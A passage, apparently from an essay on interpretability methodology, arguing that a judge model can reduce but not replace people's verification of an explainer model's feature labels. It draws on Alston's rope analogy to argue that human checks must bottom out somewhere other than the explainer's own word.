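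There are ways around this limit. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the explainer could in principle cut people's verification work to a quarter. Judging may also be easier than explaining, especially if the judge can run new texts through the subject model. The limit matters most for a judge that rereads the same twenty texts with the same abilities as the explainer. Such a judge can reduce the number of labels that people must verify, but it can't replace their verification.

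### What the checks rest on

Even these checks require trusting something, such as the software that records activations or the training that was supposed to plant a trait. As Alston argued, nobody can have fully reflective justification for any belief. He compared the problem to tying something down with a rope. We can make any particular belief as secure as we like, but we can't also tie down the rope, the rope that holds that rope, and so on.

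Even if the researcher has to stop checking somewhere, Alston's argument doesn't make the explainer's own word as good a stopping place as any other. Faulty recording software could spoil every measurement, but it would have no particular tendency to make a grammar feature look like a topic feature. If she suspects a fault, she can test the software on a small network whose activations she has worked out by hand. A second session with the explainer may well tend to confuse grammar features with topic features, and asking it again would not reveal this.
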